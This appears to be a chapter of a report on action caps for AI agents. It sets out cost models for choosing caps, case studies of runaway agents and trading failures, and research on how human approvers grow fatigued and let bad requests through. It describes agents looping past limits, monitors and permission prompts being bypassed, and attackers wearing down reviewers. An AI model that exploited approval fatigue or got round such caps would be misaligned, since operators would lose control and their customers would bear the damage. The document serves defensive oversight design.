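A false trip in the middle of the record agent's price change takes up staff time and leaves customers on two different prices, and the company may have to honor whichever price it quoted. The agent may also repeat work when it restarts. Frequent false trips can make later runaways worse, because staff may lose patience and loosen the cap.

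Each bad action in a missed runaway does damage. The company then has to find and repair the incorrect records, and some of the harm may be permanent. For example, nobody can take back a message that 500 people have read. Money is often the easiest loss to recover. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. It rented five very large servers from AWS, then repeated the order several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

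### A formula for the cap

Suppose a company's agents produce *N* bursts a month under the same cap *b*, and *S*(*b*) is the share of bursts larger than *b*. Each false trip costs *F*. There are *R* runaways a month, and each bad action does damage *d*. The expected monthly cost is then

*N·F·S*(*b*) + *R·d·b*.

The first term, the cost of false trips, falls as the cap rises, while the second, the cost of runaways, grows.

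The formula assumes that the cap has a latch, the bucket is full when a burst or runaway begins, and the refill is negligible. Every runaway therefore takes *b* actions and stops. The formula also assumes that whoever restarts a legitimate job gives it enough allowance to finish, so no job trips the cap twice.

Raising the cap by one action adds *R·d* to the monthly cost of runaways. It saves *N·F·f*(*b*) in false trips, where *f*(*b*) is the share of bursts that end at about that size. The best cap is the point at which the two are equal. If burst sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, that point is

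*b* = *m* ln(*NF*/(*Rdm*)).

The figures in this example are invented. The company has 2,000 bursts a month with a mean size of 40. A false trip costs $50, mostly for half an hour of somebody's time. A runaway happens once every 20 months, so *R* = 0.05, and each bad action costs $20 to put right. The best cap is 40 × ln(2,500), or about 313.

Agents' bursts probably have a heavier tail than that. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a burst exceeds *b* is (*u*/*b*)^α, where *u* is the smallest burst size. The coding sessions described earlier suggest an α of about 1.7 for single instructions and 1.1 for whole sessions, so 1.5 is reasonable to try. With the same mean of 40, *u* is about 13.3, and the best cap is (α*NFu*^α/(*Rd*))^(1/(α+1)), or about 556.

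| | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 313 | 556 |
| False trips a month | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Monthly cost of false trips | $40 | $371 |
| Monthly cost of runaways | $313 | $556 |
| Total monthly cost | $353 | $927 |
| False trips for each real one | 16 | 148 |

The best cap is much higher with a heavy tail than with a thin one, but it still produces nine times as many false trips. An operator who wrongly assumed a thin tail and set the cap at 313 would have about 18 false trips a month and pay $1,192 instead of $927.

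In this example, replacing the latch with a throttle would cost far more than it saved. The overnight loop described earlier would take another 8,400 actions. At one such runaway every 20 months, that adds $8,400 to the average monthly cost. A throttle would make false trips cheaper, but they cost only $40 a month under the thin tail and $371 under the heavy one.

### Why most trips should be false

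At the best cap for exponential bursts, the number of false trips for each real one is *dm*/*F*. Letting through 40 bad actions, the size of an average burst, costs $800, and a false trip costs $50, so it is worth accepting 16 false trips for each runaway the cap stops. This ratio does not depend on *N* or *R*, so if runaways become rarer, the best cap rises but the ratio stays the same.

Under the heavy tail the ratio is *db*/(α*F*). It grows with the cap, so rarer runaways make it worse.

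Seeing 15 false trips in a row therefore doesn't show that the cap is too low. In the example, the thin-tailed company would go more than a year between false trips, with runaways in that proportion, while the heavy-tailed one would see 15 false trips in two months. However, the calculation leaves out how such a ratio affects the attention of the people who review the trips.

Under the thin tail, the best cap, 313, costs $353 a month, while a cap of 213 costs $700 and a cap of 413 costs $416. Setting the cap 100 too low therefore adds over five times as much cost as setting it 100 too high. This goes against the advice to start low, but only if the operator doesn't raise the cap after the first complaints.

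### A separate cap for actions that can't be undone

The next table changes only the damage per action.

| Damage per action | Best cap, exponential | False trips a month | Best cap, Pareto | False trips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 405 | 0.08 | 1,398 | 1.9 |
| $20 | 313 | 0.8 | 556 | 7.4 |
| $200 | 221 | 8 | 222 | 30 |
| $2,000 | 129 | 80 | 88 | 118 |

More dangerous actions call for a lower cap, but the cap falls slowly. Each tenfold increase in damage per action lowers the exponential cap by 92 and divides the Pareto cap by 2.5. At $2,000 of damage per action, the company with exponential bursts would accept 80 false trips a month, and a runaway could still do $258,000 of damage. Lowering a shared cap is a poor way to protect against a few very harmful actions, because it mostly interrupts harmless ones.

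A separate cap for deletions costs much less than a shared one. Suppose the same company's agents produce 100 bursts of deletions a month, averaging three deletions each. A wrong deletion costs $1,000, and an agent starts deleting uncontrollably once every 100 months. If deletions shared the cap of 313, these runaways would cost an average of $3,130 a month. The formula gives deletions their own cap of about 15, which reduces the cost to $184 a month, including the cost of 0.7 false trips.

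Most of that gain comes from normal deletion bursts being small. The best cap is proportional to *m* but depends only on the logarithm of *d*, so grouping actions by how many of them legitimate work requires is more useful than estimating their damage precisely. Separating reversible actions from irreversible ones is a good way to group them because *m* and *d* usually both differ between the two.

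For some actions the best cap is zero, meaning that a person approves each one. With exponential bursts, zero is best when *d* is at least *NF*/(*Rm*), which is about $167,000 for these deletions. Deleting the company's main database would meet that threshold.

The operator can also make actions less harmful. If deleted records go to a recycle bin for 30 days, a wrong deletion may cost $2 instead of $200. In the first example, that change would raise the best exponential cap from 221 to 405 and cut the monthly cost from about $2,600 to $45, which is more than any choice of cap could save. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, similarly recommends blocking expensive types of server, since an agent that can start only small ones can do less damage. Blocking them would have worked on the agent that scanned DN42, which did its damage in far too few actions to reach a cap of 313.

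Making false trips cheaper helps less, but it allows a tighter cap. If the agent could save its place and resume with one click, *F* might fall from $50 to $5. The best exponential cap would then drop from 313 to 221. False trips would rise from 0.8 to 8 a month, but the monthly cost would still fall from $353 to $261.

### Two expensive runaways

A case close to the one the formula describes comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. According to the account in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a financial company used an agent to correct discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000,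 and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

That is about $3.33 a call, not counting the disruption. The agent was making at least 250 calls a minute, so a latch at 313 calls would have stopped it within about 75 seconds. If every call cost the same, the charges by then would have been roughly $1,000. Even a cap ten times too high for the agent's normal work would have prevented most of the bill. The number of false trips from such a cap would depend on the size of the agent's legitimate jobs, which Churchill does not give.

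Trading software caused a larger loss in 2012. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician updated seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. On August 1, that server ran old code that kept sending orders after filling a customer's request. From 212 customer orders, it produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $115 a trade.

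The old code originally counted the shares it bought or sold for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the code. In doing so, Knight accidentally disconnected a cap tied to the size of each job, which is the kind that best separates a burst from a runaway.

Knight also had a suitable limit in place, $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, over 3,000 times the limit. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

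Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the program kept trading, the technology team tried to find the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too. A latch would have stopped trading before anyone had to understand the cause, which would have limited the loss and kept the team's mistake from adding to it.

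### When the cap itself goes wrong

The formula covers only false trips caused by unusually large jobs, but a cap can also trip on ordinary work if the software behind it fails.

On December 14, 2020, people around the world couldn't log in to Gmail, YouTube and other Google services. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's explanation. Google was moving its login system to new software for managing storage quotas and had left parts of the old software running, which wrongly reported the login system's usage as zero. After a grace period, the automated system cut the quota to match. The account database could no longer save changes, so its data went out of date, and the login system rejected outdated data for security reasons.

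The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. Afterward, fewer than 1% of clients trying to complete interrupted uploads still had problems, according to a Google statement quoted in the software company GitLab's incident log, *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available*.

A more generous cap would not have helped, because the software that set the cap was relying on a faulty reading of zero use. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a service whose reported use was zero. Adjustable caps need a minimum as well as a maximum, so that a faulty reading can't take the cap below what ordinary work requires.

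The case also shows that *F* can have a heavy tail of its own. Suppose nearly every false trip costs $50, but one in 10,000 stops something vital and costs $1 million. The average is then about $150. In the exponential example, this raises the best cap only from 313 to 357, but an operator who estimated *F* from a few dozen routine trips would not know that the estimate left out two-thirds of the average cost.

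Google had a second failure of this kind on June 12, 2025. According to its report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the software that checks whether requests are within quota crashed after receiving a policy with blank fields, which had spread worldwide within seconds. Engineers disabled the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of the software restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Ventrata's customers had trouble with checkouts and payments.

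Google decided that in future such checks should fail open, letting requests through when the check is broken. This makes sense for a quota meant to share capacity. But a safety cap that fails open leaves the agent with no limit, perhaps when something else has broken too. The operator can divide actions as before, letting reversible ones through while the counter is down and holding deletions and payments until it recovers. Restarting stopped agents a few at a time would avoid the overload that slowed Google's recovery.

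### The trading halts of August 2015

Stock exchanges have had to adjust their limits after a series of trips. When a US share's price moves too far from its recent average, the exchanges pause trading in it for at least five minutes. On August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply at the opening, and staff at the US securities regulator later counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds.

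Some of those pauses worked as intended, because a few prices no longer reflected what the shares were worth. But a fund may hold shares in hundreds of companies, and traders who would normally have bought an underpriced fund struggled to value it while some of those shares weren't trading. The pauses probably prolonged some of the mispricing. A cap on one agent can do similar harm if other agents are waiting for its results.

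The exchanges changed the price from which they measured a share's movement, rather than simply widening the limits. When a share had no opening trade, they had been using the midpoint of the first quotes, which could be far from any realistic price. In 2016 they switched to the previous day's closing price. In 2019 the regulator approved a plan to stop doubling the limits just after the opening, so the limits for those minutes became tighter than they had been in 2015.

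A better starting point lowers *S*(*b*) at every value of *b*, so it reduces false trips without letting a larger error through. Raising the cap also reduces false trips, but it does let a larger error through. The record agent's equivalent of a better starting point would be to count only writes that don't match the new price list.

### When expected cost is the wrong guide

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $460 million as equal to a certain loss of $4.6 million. A company that could survive losing $4.6 million but not $460 million should not treat them as equal. Knight's loss left it with serious capital problems, and its parent company merged with another trading firm the following year.

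An operator in this position can choose the largest loss *L* the company could bear from one runaway and keep *b* below *L*/*d*. If the company in the example could bear $5,000, the cap would be 250 instead of 313. With exponential bursts, this raises the expected monthly cost from $353 to $443, and the extra $90 is something like an insurance premium. Under the heavy tail, the cap falls from 556 to 250 and the extra cost is about $555 a month, with 25 false trips. This extra cost is a stronger reason to look for a better way of counting than to give up the limit.

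The formula also counts only the costs the operator includes. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. Similarly, when a company spams its customers' contacts, most of the annoyance falls on the contacts. If *d* leaves out harm to other people, the cap that is best for the company will be too high for everyone else.

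*d* is also not always constant. The company's staff can repair 60 wrong records in a day, so the sixty-first may stay wrong overnight and do more harm than the first. When an agent deletes an inbox, a few important messages may account for nearly all the harm. A cap can prevent the extra harm from records left wrong overnight, but it will usually take effect too late to save those few messages.

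### How well anyone can estimate *R* and *d*

An operator can get *N* and a rough idea of *S*(*b*) from logs, and can find *F* for routine trips by timing the people who deal with them. *R* is much harder to estimate because runaways are rare. After *T* months without one, the operator can be 95% confident only that *R* is below about 3/*T*. After a year without a runaway, they could still be happening as often as every four months. Showing that *R* is no more than the 0.05 in the example would take five years without a runaway, and by then the company would have replaced the agent's model several times.

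A single runaway doesn't narrow down *R* much either. If a company has had exactly one in 20 months, the 95% range for *R* is about 0.0013 to 0.28. Across that range, the best cap varies only from 244 to 460 under the thin tail. Under the heavy tail it varies from about 280 to 2,400, so the formula gives very little guidance.

Published accidents can't be used to estimate *R*, because nobody reports how many similar agents ran without trouble. They give some idea of *d*, but mostly expensive cases make the news. The $3.33 a call in Mandiant's case and the $115 a trade at Knight come from different kinds of work, so the record agent's owner can't use either figure to estimate what a wrong price costs.

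A company can also draw too narrow a lesson from its own past accidents. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. Its loss ten months later was about 60 times as large. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only the fault that caused the first accident, without considering whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from other systems.

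An operator can learn more about *d* by staging an accident. The company could let a loop write 60 wrong prices in a copy of its database, then time how long the staff take to find and correct them. For actions that cost money directly, a price list gives the amount sooner than the bill, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. It also helps to record small loops that ended by themselves, because they are more common than disasters and give an early idea of *R*.

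If *R* is still a guess and the bursts have a heavy tail, the largest loss the company can bear is a better basis for the cap than the lowest expected cost. Setting the cap this way requires estimating *d*, which the company can test, but not how often agents run away.

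## Whether human approval of cap increases preserves the limit

A cap based on the largest loss a company can bear will still stop some legitimate work, and someone then has to decide whether the agent may continue. In the heavy-tailed example above, with its best cap of 556 actions, that person would see about 148 legitimate jobs for every runaway. The limit works only if they can approve the legitimate jobs and still refuse the runaway.

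### What an approver can add

The record agent's counter shows 60 writes in twelve seconds but not the reason for them. The agent's owner knows that the company announced new prices on Monday and has 400 customers to update. Product launches and moves to a new database cause the same kind of burst, and people usually plan them weeks ahead.

Even a quick check against a list of planned jobs helps a great deal. Suppose 95% of legitimate bursts match a job on the list, but only 5% of runaways do. About 141 of the 149 requests will match, and each of these has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being a runaway. Only the other eight or so need investigation, and each of those has roughly a 1 in 9 chance.

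With a latch, the agent stays stopped until someone answers, so approval also fails safely when nobody is there. The danger comes from the answers people give when they are there but busy.

### How a limit wears away

Each decision can be reasonable on its own. Nearly all requests come from legitimate jobs, so an approver who grants one is nearly always right. When an approver refuses a request, a colleague's job stays unfinished and the colleague complains the same day. With one runaway every 20 months, an approver who grants everything will usually go more than a year before anyone sees the harm.

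Each increase then becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose the record agent's team asks for 25% more every quarter. No request looks large beside the current cap, but after two years the cap has gone from 60 to 358, a roughly sixfold increase that nobody had to approve as a single request.

The log can have the same effect much faster. An operator who sets the cap at the largest burst on record, which is what the ranking formula gives for 19 past bursts, will raise it from 60 to 400 after one approved price change. Exceptions therefore need a separate log. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, gives another reason to be careful about learning limits from past approvals. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit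 or fatigue instead of trust.

Temporary increases also tend to outlast their purpose, because people rarely complain about a cap that is too high. Whoever lowers it has little to gain and may be blamed if the next big job hits the lower cap.

### What people do with repeated requests

The largest experiment on this is a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluators were looking for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

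The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, the separate model that checks each action in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

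A person approving prompts behind the classifier would have added little protection. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no work of their own at risk. More importantly, approving a permission prompt is a different decision from approving a cap increase. Prompts can appear hundreds of times a day in the middle of other work, while a request to raise the record agent's cap might come once a month, when the operator has time to check the price list. The results apply best to an operator whose cap is so low that the agent reaches it throughout the day.

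For such an operator, the approver's refusal rate largely determines how much damage a runaway agent does. If each approval gives the agent another 60 actions, and the approver refuses each of a runaway's requests with probability *c*, the runaway takes 60/*c* actions on average.

| Chance that the approver refuses | Average actions by a runaway |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 70% | 86 |
| 50% | 120 |
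| 13.6% | 441 |
| 5% | 1,200 |

At the testers' overall rate, a cap of 60 would restrain a fast loop about as well as an unattended cap of 441. This calculation assumes that each decision is independent, but a real approver might become suspicious at the fifth request from the same agent, or might by then be approving requests without reading them.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. A plan covers a whole job and arrives before the work starts, when it is still easy to change. People often reject a plan because they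 want the job done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allows certain commands, and Anthropic says this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% of these rules allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The standing rules are the closest to a cap increase that nobody withdraws, because they stay in force until the user remembers to remove them.

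*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to raise a cap from 60 to 400 without listing the records the agent wants to change is similarly uninformative.

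Some of the shift toward automatic approval may be sensible. In its February study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they don't intervene much more often.

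About 17% of the interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is roughly how a runaway agent looks to a user. A cap matters most when nobody is watching, because then nobody can interrupt the agent.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Psychologists have found that people become worse at spotting a target when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An approver who sees one runaway in 149 requests is looking for something rarer than the tools were in any of these conditions.

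Whether an approver catches a dangerous request depends on how rare that kind of danger is, as well as on how rare dangerous requests are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An approver who has learned to recognize a loop of failed edits may therefore still miss an agent that an attacker has taken over, because they may never have seen one.

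Some of these misses happen because people give the wrong answer by accident. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses disappear when they can correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the option to correct helped less with more realistic images of baggage. An operator could still give approvers this option with little effort by waiting a minute before an approved increase takes effect, so that the approver can withdraw the approval.

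Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people also approve bad actions that are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action separately approved about 40% of those seven. Perhaps some of them looked useful.

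People also accept consent dialogs by habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate, according to earlier research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval for AI agents. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say the same happens with repeated prompts in coding agents, though their company, Cursor, offers an automatic reviewer as an alternative to those prompts.

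### JPMorgan's raised limit

The American bank JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Common Dreams (2013), a news site that summarized a US Senate subcommittee's report on the loss, says the portfolio broke its risk limits 330 times from January through April 2012, or about four times every trading day. According to the Senate report, managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

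One of the limits applied to the whole bank's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. When the portfolio pushed the bank over this limit in January, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a 12% increase, from $125 million to $140 million, until the end of the month. But before the increase expired, the bank introduced a new way of calculating value at risk for the office that held the portfolio, which cut that office's reported figure by about half. This put the office back under its own limit, with room to take more risk. The bank later found errors in the new calculation and withdrew it in May.

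Halving the measurement has the same effect as doubling the limit, without anyone asking for an increase. The same thing can happen to an action cap. If the cap counts calls and the record agent gets a new tool that changes 100 records per call, a cap of 60 now allows 6,000 changes. An operator who requires approval for increases should therefore also require it for changes in how the cap counts actions.

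The case is less useful as evidence about attention. The people who let the breaches pass knew about them and had reasons to want the trades to continue, so a clearer warning might not have changed much.

### Citigroup's overridden warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's main London securities business meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field and created an order worth $444 billion.

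The software responded with a single pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises British banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without scrolling down. The PRA found that traders could easily click through the pop-up. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order.

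A final box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, over 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trader clicked OK. Other controls stopped most of that order, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The company lost $48 million on the trades, and the Bank of England puts the two regulators' combined fines at £61.6 million.

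The trader had checked the size of the order, but the field showing it was wrong. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which matched the trader's plan. The soft block on the order's total value couldn't show the total either, because it needed the same missing data. The trader then saw many warnings that seemed routine, and showing the true total at the end didn't help.

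A hard block on the total value would have rejected the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. A comparable mistake with an AI agent would be to let whoever starts a job also override its cap.

Citigroup had also loosened a control that stopped its trading system from selling a share if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump about, the desk that handled electronic orders raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. A well-informed person ought to approve an increase like this, since markets had changed and the old setting would have stopped good orders. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control stopped only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have stopped more at 5%. Citigroup returned the threshold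 to 5% four days later.

### Testing the approver, and asking less often

Planted test requests and fewer decisions have the most experimental support among the proposed remedies, although the experiments involved other kinds of decision.

Airports already use planted tests, with software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. One that worked was to give people short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. People then stayed alert through longer periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

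An operator wouldn't need many tests. The heavy-tailed company's approver gets about 149 requests in 20 months, one of them from a runaway. Adding 16 fake requests that deserve refusal, less than one a month, would make about one request in ten bad. In the experiment with tools, people missed 16% of targets at that rate, about half the miss rate when targets appeared in one image in a hundred. The miss rates for pictures may not apply to requests, but the operator could also use the tests to measure how good the approver is. Someone who catches only half of bad requests would catch five out of five about 3% of the time.

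The fake requests have to look like real ones, or the approver will learn to spot only the tests. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done safely, because the planted text was never connected to a command that could run.

The argument for requesting approval less often is that reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats that attention as a budget and compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. By the three-hundredth request, the busier reviewer is so used to approving that they approve a malicious one. This result comes from a model of reviewer fatigue applied to real scored data, not from an experiment on people.

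Yan's experiment let one group of people set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9. But this group let through about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with about 40% for the group that judged every action.

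The main reason seems to be that they put off most of the decisions. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval at the time. They didn't reliably save time either, once the time spent setting the rules is included. The experiment shows that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful with those that remain. It can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more, because Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways.

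A better way to reduce the number of requests is to ask for approval of the whole job at once. If the price change repeatedly hits a cap of 60, the approver has to grant six near-identical increases. A single request made beforehand, based on the new price list, gives the approver one decision about something they can check. Such a request is closer to the plans that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the time. But one mistaken approval would then cover 400 writes instead of 60, so the company would still want a program to check the records in batches as the job runs.

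### Expiry dates, reasons and outside approvers

The support for the other remedies comes mainly from cases like these two banks. An expiry date would have dealt directly with Citigroup's forgotten threshold. If the increase had lasted three months at a time, someone would have had to renew it eight times before the error in May 2022. People can renew out of habit too, but if everyone forgets, the limit goes back down. For a two-minute burst, an increase that expires after a day lasts more than long enough.

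A written reason makes an expiry date more useful, because whoever is asked to renew the increase can see whether the reason still holds. "Pandemic volatility", for example, would have looked weak by 2022. The approver should be able to check the reason, so the number of customers on the price list is better than "busy week", which anyone can write. The increase should also cover only the job described, because an agent with 340 spare writes could otherwise use them for anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one the user approved.

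*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its work. At Citigroup, the desk that loosened the threshold also had to deal with the orders the threshold stopped, so loosening it saved the desk work. Seniority doesn't solve this problem. Dimon was far above the traders at JPMorgan, but the whole bank stood to gain if their trades did well.

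An outsider also knows less about the product launch, and that knowledge was the reason to have a person approve increases. The team can supply the facts, such as the price list and the date, while the outsider checks them and decides. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests moving reviewers between tasks, auditing past decisions, and tracking whether reviewers' acceptance rates shift as they get tired.

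A fixed number of increases per quarter would make people think harder about each request and would weaken a deliberate attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. But the right number depends on whether the increases are temporary or permanent. The heavy-tailed company has about 22 false trips a quarter, so a quota of five temporary increases would leave about 17 legitimate jobs unfinished. A quota suits permanent increases much better, but it also needs a limit on size, because a team that gets only one increase a quarter has an incentive to ask for a large one.

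Permanent increases also need a review of the total rise. The approver who grants 25% each quarter needs to see that the cap started at 60, and the request won't show this unless somebody adds it. The company could require a full review, with fresh measurements of what the agent's work needs, whenever an increase would take the cap past twice its level at the last full review. At 25% a quarter, the fourth request would trigger a review, so there would be one about once a year.

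On top of these measures, the company can keep a ceiling that the approver cannot raise, like the reserve in Chen and colleagues' experiment that nothing could refill. Citigroup's hard blocks were set far too high, at $2 billion for a single share, but they still removed more than half of the mistaken order after the trader had clicked past everything else. If the record agent's price change needs 400 writes, a daily ceiling of 500 would let the approver grant it, and a tired approver could let through at most 500 bad writes in a day.

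## Whether competition pushes caps up

A tired approver can't raise a fixed cap, but the agent's vendor can, and so can a manager who wants a team to finish more work. Both are tempted to, because customers notice immediately when a cap stops legitimate work but don't see the damage it prevents. A vendor with loose caps may therefore look better than a careful one until something goes wrong.

In the heavy-tailed example, the best cap was 556 actions, with about seven false trips a month. Suppose a rival vendor sells the same agent with a cap four times as high. False trips fall to about one a month, but each runaway does four times the damage, and the average monthly cost of both errors rises from $927 to about $2,270. If the company tries the looser product for a month, it has a 95% chance of seeing no runaway, so it will probably prefer that product despite the higher average cost.

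If this pressure is strong, vendors should have raised their limits as they competed for customers. Their behavior between early 2025 and late 2026 only partly supports that.

### Quotas that ration computing

Many published cap increases are unrelated to safety. Google's *Quotas and limits*, written for its coding assistant, defines a quota as the amount of a "countable, shared resource" that a customer can use. A provider can raise such a quota because it has bought more computers.

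Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announces that the default limit for one run of a program rose from 1,024 steps to 10,000 in March 2026, and that customers can set it as high as 25,000. The limit applies to any long-running program, and the increase spares customers from splitting a big job into smaller ones.

Quotas and safety caps can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, Cursor let its coding agent make more tool calls without stopping. But a customer complained in *There’s no longer an unlimited agent‑request “Pro Mode.”* that anyone who used up their allowance now had to wait for the next billing cycle, whereas a short wait used to be enough.

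### Default limits since early 2025

The clearest increase was in Cursor's limit on tool calls. The agent originally stopped after 10 calls because it was experimental, according to the message users posted in *Get rid of agent limit*, a thread on Cursor's forum. By February 2025 the limit was 25, and Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* (2025) explained that pressing "continue" counted as a new request. By June 2025, customers on the new Pro plan had a limit of 200.

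Cursor raised its limit from 25 tool calls to 200 for customers on its new pricing, under which more calls use up more of the customer's monthly allowance. Dan Perks of Cursor gave this as the reason in *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*. Customers on team plans and the old Pro plan stayed at 25, and each further 25 calls used another request. The limit therefore rose for the customers who had started paying for the extra calls, which suggests that the old limit had mainly kept Cursor's costs down.

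Customers compared Cursor with its rivals. In *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, one pointed out that GitHub Copilot let users choose any limit. Several wanted the agent to resume by itself, and one predicted that somebody would turn this on and then complain that Cursor "charged and never stopped". When the limit went up, one user wrote in *Huge thanks to cursor* that it was the one thing they had always hoped for. Forum posters are probably more frustrated than most customers, but vendors do hear from them.

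Microsoft kept the default cap in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, at 25 requests. The default was already 25 in August 2025, when an answer copied in *How to automatically approve/continue GitHub Copilot terminal commands in VSCode?* showed readers how to change it to 250. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* still listed 25 a year later.

Microsoft has made it easier to work without approvals. Windows Report's *Visual Studio Code Adds More Autonomous AI Workflows and Cross-Device Agent Sessions* says that version 1.124 made Autopilot, a level at which the agent doesn't ask before each action, available by default. New sessions still begin with ordinary approvals unless the user chooses otherwise.

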